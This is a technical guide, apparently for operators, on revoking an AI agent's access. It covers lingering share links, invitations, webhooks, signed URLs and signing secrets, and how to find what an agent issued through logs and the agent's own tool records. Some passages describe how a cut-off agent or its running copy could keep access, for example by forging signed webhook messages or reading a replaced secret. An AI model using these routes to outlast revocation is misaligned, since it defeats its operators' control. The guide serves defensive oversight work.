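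Google's guide to suspension doesn't mention links that anyone can open. These links probably keep working, because nothing in the guide suggests that suspension changes a file's permissions. Two administrators' practices also suggest this. In *How are old, suspended accounts best handled?*, Foster (2025) asked how others deal with suspended accounts whose files people still use. Ian Crew of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that his team moves the files of people who leave into holding accounts that can't share outside the university, so that outsiders lose access. Martin Främke of the International School of Hamburg puts suspended accounts under a rule that blocks all their sharing, which would be unnecessary if suspension already did so. Neither describes testing an open link, but an operator can check by opening one in a private browser window after suspending the account.

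Deletion has a much larger effect. Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization* says that Google keeps a deleted user's Drive files for 20 days, but that they are accessible only if an administrator restores the user. The client's link should therefore fail soon after the deletion and work again if the firm restores the account within 20 days. After that, Google deletes the files permanently.

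The firm can avoid this by transferring the files to another user. Google's *Options to preserve former employee data* says a transfer doesn't change who has access, so the client can keep using the same link. If an administrator requests the transfer as part of the deletion, Google suspends the agent's account until the transfer finishes and then deletes it. If the transfer fails, Google doesn't delete the account, and an operator who misses the error message may believe it's gone.

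Some small teams join Google's services by confirming an email address instead of proving they own a web domain. When such a team removes a user, Google turns the account into a personal one, which keeps its files unless an administrator first transfers them to an account the team controls. If the agent had such an account, whoever controls it can still sign in and open the files. The links presumably still work, and the operator can no longer manage the files or the links.

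Files in a shared drive don't have this problem because no individual owns them. Removing the agent from the drive ends the agent's access but not the client's. According to Google's *Shared drives overview*, anyone listed in a file's own permissions can open it even when the drive has no members left. If the agent was the only member of a project's drive, outsiders may still be able to read files in it after the agent loses access, although only an administrator can manage the drive.

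Moving a file into a shared drive differs from transferring it to a new owner. Google says that after a move, only the drive's members and people the file was directly shared with can open it. Taken literally, this means an open link stops working, so a firm that wants to keep the client's link should test it after the move.

### OneDrive and SharePoint

According to Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion*, Microsoft starts deleting an account's OneDrive only when the account is deleted from Entra ID. Blocking sign-in or removing the account's licence doesn't start the process, but Microsoft archives a OneDrive on its 93rd day without a licence.

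Administrators report that sharing continues while an account is disabled. In *What happens to a user's OneDrive when they are disabled?*, a Microsoft forum discussion, a participant called Theebay said that after a firm renamed some disabled users, colleagues complained that they could no longer open files those users had shared. The colleagues must therefore have been able to open the files until the renaming. Theebay hadn't yet tested sharing with outsiders.

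If the firm deletes the agent's account, the default schedule is as follows:

1. On day 0, the administrator deletes the account and Microsoft marks its OneDrive for deletion.
2. For 30 days, Microsoft keeps the OneDrive and gives the account's manager access to it.
3. On about day 30, Microsoft moves the OneDrive to a recycle bin, and users can no longer open anything shared from it.
4. On about day 123, after 93 days in the bin, the OneDrive is gone.

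Users lose access at the third step, so they presumably keep it during the second. The client could therefore still open the report nearly a month after the firm deleted the agent. Administrators can change the 30-day period. One participant in the forum discussion had set it to "something like 7 years", which is a sensible precaution for former employees' files but could also keep a deleted agent's links working that long. Retention policies and legal holds can also alter the schedule.

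Microsoft emails the manager when the period begins and again seven days before it ends. An agent's account may not have a manager. If the firm hasn't named a secondary owner either, nobody receives the warnings or automatic access to the files, and the client's report disappears when the period ends.

This schedule applies to the agent's own OneDrive. If the agent saved a report in a team's SharePoint site, the report and its link remain after the agent's account is deleted.

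In 2026, Microsoft added an expiration policy for links that work across an organisation, with worldwide release scheduled from mid-March to late May (*Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, 2026). Administrators can set separate maximum link lifetimes for SharePoint and OneDrive, suggest a shorter default to users, and make exceptions for particular sites. The policy is off by default, so these links still don't expire unless an administrator turns it on.

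New links get the expiry at creation, but Microsoft applies it to an older link only when someone next uses that link. Suppose the firm sets a 30-day limit in June, and nobody uses an organisation link from January again until September. The 30 days would presumably start then, and the link would last until October. The policy also doesn't affect the link that the agent sent to the client, because it covers only organisation links, which outsiders can't use.

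### What Entra removes when an operator deletes an agent

Microsoft Entra creates agents from a template called a blueprint. Each agent identity belongs to one blueprint and can have one user account, which owns the OneDrive. According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes the blueprint, a background task deletes all its agent identities and their user accounts. The task may run hours or days later. Administrators can restore the deleted objects for 30 days, but after the task has run they have to restore each agent identity separately.

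Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the user accounts after someone deletes the agent or its blueprint. In an FAQ, Microsoft says the accounts remain, can't authenticate, and don't appear as disabled or deleted, and it tells administrators to delete them by hand. Its deletion instructions describe an automatic clean-up but also give a command for accounts that the clean-up misses.

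None of these three documents mentions the agent's files or share links, but their disagreement matters for links because the OneDrive schedule starts only when the user account is deleted. If the cascade works, the agent's links should last until 30 days after the account is deleted. The guide to the cascade says Entra deletes leftover accounts when it permanently removes the blueprint's main record, about 30 days after the original deletion, which would make the longest wait about 60 days. But if the account remains, as the list of questions says, the schedule never starts and the links have no deadline. An operator should check that the agent's user account appears among the deleted users, and delete it by hand if it doesn't.

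Disabling the agent stops it from authenticating but leaves every object in place, including the account that owns the files. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* also describes policies that stop Entra from issuing tokens to an agent's user account. Neither step should affect a client using an Anyone link, which works without a token.

### Dropbox

Dropbox used to delete most of a member's view links when an administrator deleted the member, but it left edit links active. This could break links in finished work. In *Re-enable shared links from a deleted user account on Dropbox business*, akash_bescanada asked for help after a team deleted the account of a former colleague whose links were in many reports the team had already issued.

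Dropbox has since attached links to the content instead of the person who shares it. According to the University of Michigan, Dropbox made the change for new file links in October 2023 and finished converting the university's older links in December 2024. According to Dropbox's *Admins* guide to deleting members, updated in November 2026, view and edit links to team content stay active after a member is deleted.

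Dropbox share links work only while the content remains shared. An administrator can transfer a deleted member's files to a colleague, but only once and only within the period for which Dropbox keeps old versions. After that, the files may be unrecoverable, and links to them should fail.

According to Dropbox, a file can have at most one view link and one edit link under the new design. If an employee and the agent both share report.pdf for viewing, they send out the same link. Cancelling it to cut off the agent's readers also cuts off the employee's, and a new password or expiry date applies to everyone. The W3C draft recommends a separate link for each recipient, but the agent would have to save a separate copy of the report for each one to do that.

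### Box

When an administrator makes a Box user inactive, Box by default blocks everyone's access to that user's content. This helps an operator whose agent has been sharing the wrong files, but it can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. A customer at a large organisation wrote in *Stop disabling access to content when its owner account is deactivated* that the organisation's help desk received one or two requests a day to reinstate a former employee's folder.

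Box's *Introducing a new feature to keep inactive user content available for collaborators* describes an option, on its Business Plus plan and above, that preserves existing collaborators' access while the content's owner is inactive. An administrator can switch it on or off at any time during that period. Box mentions only collaborators, so a client with an open link may not keep access.

A Box employee replying to Chris J (2025), in *Can Inactive Users Be Deleted Automatically?*, explained that removing a user's access to Box through Azure AD (now Entra) sets the Box account to inactive. If the consultancy's agent has accounts on both services, cutting it off in Entra may therefore close off its Box files but leave its OneDrive files open.

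Box's *Deleting Managed Users* lists three choices for administrators deleting a user who owns content: make the user inactive, transfer the content, or delete both the user and the content. The first is the default, so an administrator who clicks through quickly may not delete anything.

An agent may own items that don't appear in its folders. Some Box products, including its AI tools and its workflow product Automate, create items that belong to a user but aren't among the files the user can see. Box's *Additional collaboration setting* announces a control that lets administrators restrict sharing of these items.

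### Ending a link by destroying the document

When a firm deletes an owner's account without transferring the files, the client still has permission to open the document, but the link fails because the file no longer exists.

Dead share links are easy to revive by accident. The University of Illinois' *Access Files from Deactivated Box Accounts* says that reactivating a deleted account makes its share links work again. Box's *Shared Links Frequently Asked Questions* says that a file recovered from the trash also keeps its original link, unless the link had a customised address. If a firm deletes a leaked report and later restores it for its records, the leaked link may open it again.

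A transfer preserves the document and usually its permissions. This suits the consultancy when a project ends, because the client's link keeps working and the new owner can manage it. But if the agent shared files with the wrong people, they usually keep their access too. *Archiving and removing collaborators access* (cmoses2, 2026) describes a firm that transferred former employees' Box files to an administrator and found that everyone the employees had shared them with could still open them. The operator has to remove those permissions separately.

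### Limits set for a whole organisation

An administrator can also restrict sharing without finding individual links. The University of Cambridge has switched off Anyone links in Microsoft 365, so its users must enter each recipient's email address. An agent using a Cambridge user's account should face the same restriction. The university's guidance covers new links but not what happened to existing ones, which an operator would need to know after cutting off an agent.

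The rule Främke uses in Hamburg does affect existing sharing. Moving a suspended account into a particular administrative group makes everything it has shared unavailable, and moving it out restores access. This resembles negative revocation in Hagström and colleagues' classification, which blocks a permission without deleting it. The school waits 13 months for people to notice missing files before it deletes the account. Crew warned that restored files don't reappear in Google's "Shared with me" list, so people can find them again only if they know the address. A client who kept the agent's email would still have that address.

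### Short-lived download addresses

These services also generate addresses that don't last nearly as long as share links. To download a file from OneDrive or SharePoint, a program first sends a request with its access token. Microsoft's server replies with a second address, from which the program fetches the file without a token. Microsoft calls this a preauthenticated download URL and warns that it might expire within minutes. Box's single-use transfer links serve a similar purpose.

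Such an address is a bearer capability until it expires. Most programs follow it without displaying it, but a program can request it as text, and an agent could paste that text into an email. The consultancy's client would then find a dead link the next day. Microsoft provides a separate command, createLink, for long-lived links. Developers can easily confuse the names, so an operator who sees "link" in an agent's tool list should check which command the tool calls.

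Microsoft doesn't say whether revoking the program's token cancels download addresses the program has already received. It probably doesn't, since the addresses work without the token, so an agent that requested many of them just before the cut-off could go on downloading those files for a few minutes. "Within minutes" means that an address may fail that soon, not that it will. If an operator finds one in a leaked message, the safest way to check whether it still works is to open it.

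## What happens to the agent's invitations and webhooks?

Revoking an agent's access doesn't reliably cancel its invitations or webhooks. Services store both as separate records, and few providers say what happens to them when the agent's token or account is removed. Slack, a workplace messaging service, explains the most. Its incoming webhooks may keep working after the person who created them leaves, depending on the app's permissions and on who else maintains the app. Unlike a download link, an invitation makes anyone who accepts it a member, and cancelling the invitation afterwards doesn't remove them.

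### Unused invitations and accepted memberships

An invitation link lets its holder join a group. When someone joins, the service adds their account to the group's member list. From then on, the service checks the account, so that person no longer needs the link.

Suppose the consultancy's agent emails a client a link to the firm's Slack workspace, and six of the client's employees join. The firm then cuts off the agent and deactivates the link. Nobody else can join, but the six new members keep their access until an administrator deactivates each of their accounts. According to Slack's *Deactivate a member's account*, deactivation removes a person from every channel and signs them out on all devices, but doesn't delete their messages or files.

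On Discord, a chat service divided into communities called servers, an invitation can also give people roles, which control the channels they can see. According to Discord's *Using Community Invites*, these roles remain after the invitation expires or someone deletes it, so a person or a bot has to remove them. Existing members who accept the invitation also receive the roles, so an operator who checks only for new members after a cut-off would miss any existing members who gained access to a private channel.

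Some memberships can be set to expire. On Slack's paid plans, owners and administrators can invite people as guests, limit them to chosen channels and set a time limit on their accounts. Ordinary members can't invite guests, so an agent using an ordinary member's account can't either.

Discord has a "temporary" setting for invitations. cappylab's *invites_create_channel*, which documents a tool that lets agents create Discord invitations, says the setting removes members who don't get a role. If the invitation also gives a role, everyone who accepts it gets one, so the setting presumably removes nobody.

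### How long an unused invitation lasts

| Service | Expiry | Number of uses | If the inviter is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack link | 30 days, or a date the creator chooses | Up to 400 people | Unknown |
| Discord link | 24 hours by default; up to 7 days, or never | Unlimited by default; otherwise 1 to 100 | Keeps working, according to users |
| GitHub invitation | 7 days | One invited person | Unknown |
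| Telegram link | None unless the creator sets one | Unlimited unless the creator sets a limit | Unknown |

The Slack figures come from Slack's *Invite new members to your workspace*, which warns that anyone who clicks an invite link can join. Invite links aren't available in workspaces that use single sign-on, where employees log in through a central company account. Invitations that Slack sends to individual email addresses also last 30 days.

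Slack administrators manage invitation links and pending email invitations under separate tabs, so an operator who clears the list of links can overlook the emails. Slack's *Manage pending invitations and invitation links for your workspace* says administrators can see who set up each link and deactivate it. They can also renew expired links, so a colleague could reopen access that the operator thought had ended.

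The Discord limits appear in Discordeno's *CreateChannelInvite*, part of a programming library that copies Discord's own settings. An expiry of 0 means the link never expires, and a limit of 0 uses means any number of people can use it. An agent that enters 0 as the expiry to mean "as short as possible" would create a permanent link. The agent tool from cappylab has the same defaults as Discord, so an agent that leaves the options blank creates a link that any number of people can use for a day.

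The evidence that Discord invite links keep working after their creators are gone comes from users. *Auto-Delete Invite Links From Banned Members*, a feature request, reports that banned members' links stayed open and that people joined through them on more than one occasion. In *Do server invites still last after the creator's account is deleted?*, someone replied that the invitation should still work and show an invalid user as its creator, but didn't mention testing this. Neither source concerns a bot, but an operator who removes a bot should assume that its links still work until someone deletes them.

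Telegram, a messaging app, lets a bot create invitation links to a chat it administers. The *create chat invite link* documentation for aiogram, a Python library for Telegram bots, defines a link's limit as the maximum number of people who can be members at the same time after joining through it. If the limit is ten and one person leaves, an eleventh can presumably join. Telegram describes the limit more simply as the maximum number of users who can join with the link. The limit is therefore not a reliable guide for an operator who needs to know how many people have read a chat.

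A Telegram link can also require an administrator to approve each person. Such a link is much safer for an agent to send, because its holder can only ask to join. If the agent created a link that doesn't require approval, other administrators see its address with the second part replaced by dots, according to aiogram. The operator can't test the link from that view and needs the full address from the agent's records.

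GitHub sends each invitation to a specific account or email address instead of issuing a link for a whole group. The operator should still check the list of collaborators after cutting off the agent, because cancelling a pending invitation doesn't remove people who have already accepted.

### Incoming webhooks let any holder post

An incoming webhook is an address that accepts messages from outside. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* describes an address that contains a secret and belongs to one user and one channel. A program can post to the channel by sending text to that address, without logging in.

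Slack considers the risk limited, because a holder can't post as an arbitrary user or choose another channel. But the message appears under the app's usual name. If the consultancy's staff are used to instructions from "Report Agent", a holder could use that name to tell them that a client's bank details have changed. An operator also can't confine the webhook to the office network, because Slack's option to restrict an app's tokens to listed network addresses doesn't apply to incoming webhooks.

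A holder can do more with a Discord webhook. According to Discord's *Webhook Resource*, each message can have a different sender name and picture, and can include files or a poll. The holder can also rename or delete the webhook using only the secret token in its address. An operator who finds the address in a log can therefore delete the webhook without administrator rights on the server, and an agent can delete its own webhook the same way. cappylab's *webhooks_delete_with_token* describes a tool for this, but the tool deletes nothing unless the caller confirms the action and practice mode is off, so the operator should check that the webhook is gone.

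### When Slack removes a webhook

Slack's treatment of a webhook after its creator leaves depends on the app's scopes, which are the permissions the app requests. Slack's *App lifecycle & distribution* gives two rules:

- If the app uses only the scopes for bots, incoming webhooks, commands and basic identity, Slack generally leaves it installed. In the workspace where the app was built, however, Slack uninstalls it once the last creator or collaborator leaves or becomes a guest.
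- If the app has any other scope, Slack uninstalls it when the person who installed it leaves or becomes a guest.

Suppose two employees of the consultancy maintain an app that only posts the agent's messages to a channel. The webhook keeps working if one of them leaves, but stops once both have left. If the app could also read the channel's history, it would stop as soon as the employee who installed it left.

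Slack says in its help pages that deactivating a member revokes their API tokens but leaves incoming webhooks active. Deactivating the employee account behind an agent may therefore end the agent's token access but leave its webhook active.

A webhook that stops working after its creator leaves can also cause harm. *The Case of the Disappearing Slack Notifications* (2019) describes a team that noticed it was receiving Slack messages about successful jobs but not about some failed ones. Slack was rejecting the failure messages with the error "no_service", which means that a webhook is disabled, removed or invalid. An intern had set up that notification, and the firm had recently deactivated the intern's account. The team's program didn't handle the error, so nobody was warned. The team inferred the cause from Slack's documentation and didn't test it, but the explanation fits the rules above.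 Workspace administrators could list deactivated apps only in chronological order, which made it hard to find those that had belonged to people who left.

Revoking the app's token is less certain to disable its webhook. Slack's *auth.revoke method* says that revoking a bot's token deactivates the bot and takes it out of its channels but doesn't uninstall the app. It doesn't mention webhooks. Slack's *app_uninstalled* says that an app isn't uninstalled until its final user and bot tokens are revoked, so an app with several tokens can stay installed after an operator revokes one. After revoking the token, the operator should post a harmless message through the webhook and remove the app if the message arrives.

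Slack's *Remove apps and custom integrations from your workspace* explains how to remove an app or revoke one member's authorisation of it. Revoking a single authorisation disrupts fewer people if several teams use the app, but Slack doesn't say on that page whether doing so also cancels that member's webhooks.

Slack also searches for leaked webhook addresses and revokes them. This helps if an agent publishes an address in a public code repository, but Slack is unlikely to find one in a client's inbox.

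### Addresses that start a workflow

Some incoming addresses start a program instead of posting a message. Azure Logic Apps, Microsoft's service for automated workflows, creates an address with its own signature for each workflow that starts on a web request. The signature is in a field called sig, as in a SAS. Anyone with the address can start the workflow, unless its owner has added other restrictions.

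The signature comes from a key that belongs to the workflow's Azure resource. As with a SAS signed with a storage account key, deleting the agent's account shouldn't affect the address, but regenerating the key cancels every address signed with it. Disabling the workflow is simpler if no one needs it any more.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, offers similar trigger addresses for apps built on its Forge platform. In *Integrating External Services in Atlassian Forge*, a developer reports testing these addresses in October 2025. Uninstalling the app made its address invalid, but reinstalling it made the same address work again. An operator who uninstalls a Forge app because its address has leaked should therefore replace the address before reinstalling the app.

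### Outgoing subscriptions keep sending data

With an outgoing subscription, a service sends messages to an address whenever certain events happen. If an agent creates one, the service keeps sending data to the address the agent chose, whether or not the agent is running. The recipient doesn't need a password for the service, because the service makes the connection.

This is dangerous if someone else controls the address. A subscription might send the details of every change in a private project to a server outside the firm. Even if the firm controls the server at first, it might later give up the domain, and the next owner could then receive the messages.

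According to Discord's documentation, a user connects a GitHub repository to a Discord channel by entering a Discord webhook address in the repository's settings and selecting which events to send. The connection then has two records, a subscription at GitHub and a webhook at Discord. Deleting the webhook stops the messages from arriving but leaves the subscription in place. Deleting only the subscription leaves the webhook address active, so anyone who has it can still post to the channel.

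RingCentral, a business communications company, warns developers about the same problem. In its example, Priya installs an add-in that creates a webhook in another service, and the webhook remains there after she uninstalls the add-in. RingCentral recommends that the application remove the webhook, and the application can subscribe to a notification of the uninstall to know when to do this. This fails if the application is an agent that the operator has just shut down, because nothing is running to receive the notification.

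In *Dynamic Webhook*, a Jira user describes another difficulty. An employee had created a subscription through an app and then left the company. His successor tried to delete it and got a success response, but the subscription remained. Jira allowed only one address per app, so the successor couldn't create a replacement either. This is one person's report, and the cause is unclear. An operator can catch the problem by listing the subscriptions again after deleting one.

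Slack sends an app's event messages to an address stored in the app's settings, and a change to that address takes effect immediately in every workspace that has the app installed. Removing a permission from the settings doesn't change tokens that Slack has already issued. They keep the permission until someone revokes them or uninstalls the app, so events that depend on it probably continue.

The table shows how each kind of webhook responds to the usual ways of cutting off an agent.

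| Webhook | Uninstalling the app | Revoking the token | Removing the creator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack incoming webhook | Stops | Unknown | Depends on the app's scopes and collaborators |
| Slack event messages | Should stop | Unknown | Stop if Slack uninstalls the app |
| Discord incoming webhook | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GitHub subscription | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jira dynamic webhook | Unknown | Unknown | Kept in one user's report |
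| Forge trigger address | Stops until someone reinstalls the app | Unknown | Unknown |
| Azure Logic Apps address | No app to uninstall | Should keep working | Should keep working |

Discord records which user and which application created a webhook, but its reference doesn't explain what happens to the webhook when either is removed. For webhooks that copy announcements from another server, the record omits that server's details if the creator has lost access to it, so the record itself must remain after access is lost. On Discord and GitHub, the operator can avoid the uncertainty by deleting the webhook itself.

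### Forging a signed message

An agent that checks webhook messages with a shared signing secret can also forge them, because the same secret makes and checks the signature.

Slack publishes a worked example with a real calculation. The message reports that a user called roadrunner ran the command /webhook-collect. Slack joins a version number, a timestamp and the message body with colons, then computes

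*s* = HMAC(*K*, "v0:" + *t* + ":" + *body*)

where *K* is the signing secret, 8f742231b10e8888abcd99yyyzzz85a5, and *t* is 1531420618, a count of seconds that corresponds to 18:36:58 UTC on 12 July 2018. The result begins a2114d57. Slack sends the body with the timestamp and *s* in separate headers. The receiver then takes four steps:

1. It reads the timestamp and rejects the message if the time differs from its own clock by more than five minutes.
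2. It joins the version, timestamp and body exactly as they arrived.
3. It computes the HMAC of that text with its own copy of *K*.
4. It accepts the message only if the result matches *s*.

Suppose the consultancy's agent performed these checks, and so saw *K*, before the firm cut it off. A copy of the agent that is still running, or someone who finds *K* in its logs, writes a new message in which the finance director approves an invoice. The forger takes the current time as *t*, computes *s* and sends the message, *t* and *s* to the receiver. The receiver's checks all pass. None of them involves the agent's account, so disabling the account or revoking its tokens doesn't stop the forgery. Slack's Python library includes a function that generates a valid signature from the secret, a timestamp and a body, so the forger doesn't need special software.

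A forger can get around the five-minute limit by using the current time. The limit prevents replays, in which someone resends a copy of a genuine message without needing the secret. Seismic's *Signing secret validation*, written for developers who build on the company's sales software, says that its webhook deliveries have no timestamp to check. Unless the receiver recognises repeated messages some other way, it could accept a delivery that the agent saved months earlier, provided the secret hasn't changed.

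A receiver can add a check that the agent can't pass just by knowing *K*. Slack supports mutual TLS, in which the sender also proves its identity with a certificate when it opens the connection. A forger who has *K* but not the private key for Slack's certificate can't pass that check. Slack presents this as another way to authenticate requests, but a firm could require both.

### Replacing the secret without losing messages

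To stop forgeries by someone who knows the secret, the operator has to replace it. If the sender switches to a new secret before the receiver does, the receiver rejects genuine messages. An overlap period avoids this. When a developer generates a new secret, Seismic keeps the old one and signs each request with both. The receiver can check either signature, so it can switch when it is ready.

Suppose the firm starts such a change at noon.

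| Time | Secrets the sender signs with | Secret the receiver accepts | Can someone with the old secret forge messages? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 12:00 | Old | Old | Yes |
| 12:00 to 12:10 | Old and new | Old | Yes |
| 12:10 to 13:00 | Old and new | New | No |
| After 13:00 | New | New | No |

The risk of forgery ends at 12:10, when the receiver stops accepting the old secret. Deleting that secret from the sender an hour after the start doesn't affect the risk. If the firm has several receivers, each remains open to forgery until someone updates it, so an operator can't conclude from the new secret in the sender's settings that the work is finished.

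Slack has a "Regenerate" button for the signing secret but doesn't mention a period when both the old and new secrets work. It promises that an old client secret stays valid for 24 hours, but apps use the client secret to identify themselves when requesting tokens, not to check messages. An operator who confuses the two secrets could expect to have a day to update the receiver and lose messages in the meantime.

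When the sender signs with only one secret at a time, the receiver can accept both the old and new secrets for a while. This gradual change suits a finished project, as it does with Azure's two storage keys. If the agent has been misbehaving, the firm should stop accepting the old secret immediately, even if some genuine messages fail.

The operator also has to store the new secret where the agent can't read it. Many firms keep such secrets in a shared store that their programs read from. If the agent still has access to that store when the operator replaces the secret, it can fetch the new one and continue.

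## How can an operator find what an agent issued?

An operator can usually list the share links, invitations and webhooks an agent created, because a service had to store each one. AWS and Azure keep no such list of S3 presigned URLs or Azure SASs signed with an account key, and can record only their use. To find unused links, the operator has to search the agent's own records or work out which keys the agent could have signed with.

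With Google's signBlob or Azure's delegation keys, the agent has to contact the provider before it can sign a URL. The provider can record that contact, but the record may not show which file the agent shared.

### What each provider records

| Capability | Record of creation | Record of use | On by default? | Field that names the signer or creator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 presigned URL | None | CloudTrail data events, S3 server access logs | No | accessKeyId and arn in CloudTrail, Requester in the access logs |
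| Google signed URL made with a downloaded key | None | Data Access logs | No | principalEmail |
| Google signed URL made through signBlob | Each call to signBlob | Data Access logs | No, for either | principalEmail, which names the caller at signing and the signer at use |
| Azure account SAS or service SAS | None | Storage logs | No | None, but AuthenticationHash identifies the link |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Each request for a key, but not each link | Storage logs | No, for either | RequesterUpn, on the request for the key |
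| Google Drive share link | A change in the file's visibility | Views, edits and downloads | Depends on the Workspace edition | Actor, with App ID for the program |
| Microsoft 365 Anyone link | AnonymousLinkCreated | AnonymousLinkUsed | Yes | User |
| GitHub webhook | hook.create | Not in the audit log | Yes | actor |

Storage providers leave these logs off by default, and the customer pays for them. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says they are off for every service except some BigQuery ones. WithSecure points out that an administrator may see little reason to pay for logging on a bucket that is already private. But nobody can recover a log that the service didn't write, so the operator should turn logging on before the agent starts work. Logging that starts at the cut-off still records any link that somebody opens afterwards.

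### Finding presigned requests in S3's logs

S3 can record requests in its server access logs and in CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log. According to AWS, a request made with a presigned URL appears in either log with the authentication type "QueryString", instead of the usual "AuthHeader", and with the parameter X-Amz-Expires. The operator should search for entries that have both, because other requests can also carry a signature in the query string. Uploads through signed web forms, a related method, have the type "HtmlForm", so they need a separate search.

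An operator can learn most of what matters about a link from a single log record. In WithSecure's CloudTrail sample, someone reads the file payload.txt at 16:48:09 UTC on 30 January 2023. The record shows a signing time of 16:14:48 and a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, so the link was 33 minutes old and would expire at 17:14:48. It also includes the IAM user, personal_research, and the access key ID. An operator reading this at 17:00 would know which key to deactivate, and that the link would expire in about 15 minutes anyway.

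If one tool server signs links for three agents, the records of all their links show the server's key. AWS suggests grouping these records by requester to see which accounts sign links, by bucket to see what they share, and by network address or browser to see who opens them. The visitor's program supplies the browser name, so the name can reveal a pattern but can't prove who the visitor was.

An operator checking whether a cut-off worked could mistake an unrelated "AccessDenied" entry for proof that it did. A browser that opens a presigned URL may also ask the bucket for favicon.ico, the browser tab icon, and S3 refuses that request because the link doesn't cover the file. In WithSecure's sample log, this refusal appears in the same second as the successful download of the linked file. The operator should look only at entries for the file in question.

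A link that nobody has opened appears in neither log. Suppose the consultancy's agent signs five links on Monday and clients open three of them by Wednesday. The logs then show only those three. If the agent signed the links with a permanent key, the other two could first appear there a week or more later, so an empty log is no reason to leave that key active.

### What Azure and Google can add

Azure's storage logs can show when an agent requested a key to sign user delegation SASs. According to *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025), a guide for investigators on Microsoft's security blog, each request leaves a GetUserDelegationKey event with the name of the account that made it. The event doesn't show how many links the agent signed with the key, but they all expire within seven days of the request. If the agent last requested a key on 3 June, all its delegation links will have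 expired by 10 June.

Azure also helps an operator match a used link to a client. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* explains that the logs leave out the SAS itself but include a hash of its signature, in a field called AuthenticationHash. The matching works like this:

1. The firm takes the sig value from each link it has sent out.
2. It decodes the characters that web addresses write in a special form, such as %2B for a plus sign.
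3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. It looks for that hash in the logs.

The hash of a link's signature stays the same wherever the request comes from, so the operator can see that someone used a client's link from the client's office and then from an unknown network. The firm can keep a list of clients and hashes without keeping any working links, because nobody can recover a signature from its hash.

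Some log entries marked "SAS" don't come from a shared link. Azed and colleagues found that when someone opens Azure Storage Explorer, a desktop program, with an account key, the logs record the first listing of files as "AccountKey" but later uploads and downloads as "SAS". An employee's ordinary work can therefore look like a client using a link. An operator can recognize it by the earlier "AccountKey" listing from the same address.

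On Google Cloud, the operator can look for calls to signBlob in the audit logs. Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging* says that customers can't turn on logging of these calls for the signing service alone, so they have to enable Data Access logs for the whole IAM interface or for all services. No setting will add the file's name to these records. The text that Google signs for a URL contains a hash of the future request, so even a complete copy of the text wouldn't reveal the name. The operator can learn that report-agent had something signed as link-signer at 10:14, but needs another source to find out what it was.

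According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, a signed URL can carry up to four pieces of custom information, such as a job number, which appear in the log when someone uses the link. The agent has to add these labels when it signs the URL, either in the query string or as headers that the holder must send. Links meant for people need the query string, because someone who clicks a link in an email sends no special headers. The signature covers the labels, so a holder who removes one breaks the link. But the labels are only as reliable as the program that writes them, and an agent that signs in its own code could enter another agent's job number.

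The same page lists the creation of HMAC keys among the events that Google always logs. In 2024, Traxler found no such log entries for keys belonging to user accounts, and it is unclear from the page whether that has changed. An operator can check by creating a test key under an employee's account and looking for the log entry.

If the operator can't list the links, they can still find out which keys the agent could have used. Azure logs each retrieval of a storage account's keys. The security company Elastic publishes a rule that detects these retrievals, *Azure Storage Account Keys Accessed by Privileged User*, and advises replacing any key retrieved without good reason. Elastic cautions that some alerts are harmless, because administrators often retrieve keys when they set up a new storage account. If the agent's identity appears in these logs, the operator should assume that the agent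 could have signed links covering everything in the storage account.

The equivalent on Google Cloud is the Service Account Token Creator role, which includes the right to call signBlob. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* shows that granting this role creates a log entry. An operator who finds that report-agent received the role on two service accounts has two possible signers to check.

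### Finding the agent behind an employee's name

Share links are easier to list, but an agent that works through an employee's account may appear in the log as that employee. In Microsoft 365, where audit logging is on by default, the operator can search for sharing events and export them to a spreadsheet. Microsoft lists separate events for creating and using an Anyone link, and each record identifies the shared file. Sending and accepting a site invitation are also separate events. Microsoft warns that the person who accepts may not be the person invited, so the operator should compare their addresses.

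An operator can separate the agent's links from the employee's only if the log has a field for the agent. In May 2026, Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary examined a record with such a field. For *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, he staged a case in which an agent called Agent001 emailed an outsider on his behalf. The record lists Graeber's address as the user and Agent001's identifier in a field called AgentId. It also lists the recipient, so an operator could tell who first held any link in the message. The employee's mailbox may be less help, because the record shows that the agent sent the email with the option to save a copy in the sent items turned off.

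Graeber's first record contained a network address belonging to Microsoft. He found the sender's real address only by matching the request's identifier to an entry in a second log, which the operator must also have enabled. His example involved an email rather than a share link, and AgentId doesn't appear in Microsoft's description of sharing events. An operator who plans to filter share links by agent should therefore have the agent share a harmless file and check whether the resulting record includes AgentId.

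Google Workspace's *Drive log events* describes fields that identify the program that performed an action and show whether it acted on a user's behalf. If the consultancy's agent shares report.pdf through an employee's account, the log should list the employee as the actor, along with the agent's app. Searches cover only the last seven days by default, so they would miss a link made two weeks before the cut-off unless the operator changes the dates. The log also records views by people who aren't signed in, but it shows them as anonymous and without a network address, so the operator can see that somebody opened the report but not whether it was the client.

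According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the owners of an enterprise account can filter the audit log for Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, and see 180 days of its activity. Each entry names the person who started the work. Entries from the same agent session share an identifier, so an operator can collect everything the agent did in one session.

When another company's agent uses an employee's token, its actions probably appear in the audit log under the employee's name. But GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for the token behind an action, including its ID and a hash of it. An operator who knows which token the agent used can find the agent's actions by searching for that token, provided the employee didn't also use it for other work.

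### The agent's own records as an inventory

When an agent signs a link itself, the record of its tool calls is often the only evidence that the link was created. The record typically contains the tool's name, the instructions the agent gave it, the result and the time. The consultancy's record might show that the agent requested a seven-day link to report.pdf at 10:14 and emailed it to the client at 10:15. Those entries identify both the link and its first holder, which no storage log does.

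The record is much less complete when the agent can run code. A script that signs 200 links and saves them in a spreadsheet may leave a single entry, "ran make_links.py", followed by whatever the script printed. To reconstruct the links, the operator would need the script and its input files, which may have been deleted with the agent's working environment. If the agent had a signing key and could run code, it may have issued more links than its records show.

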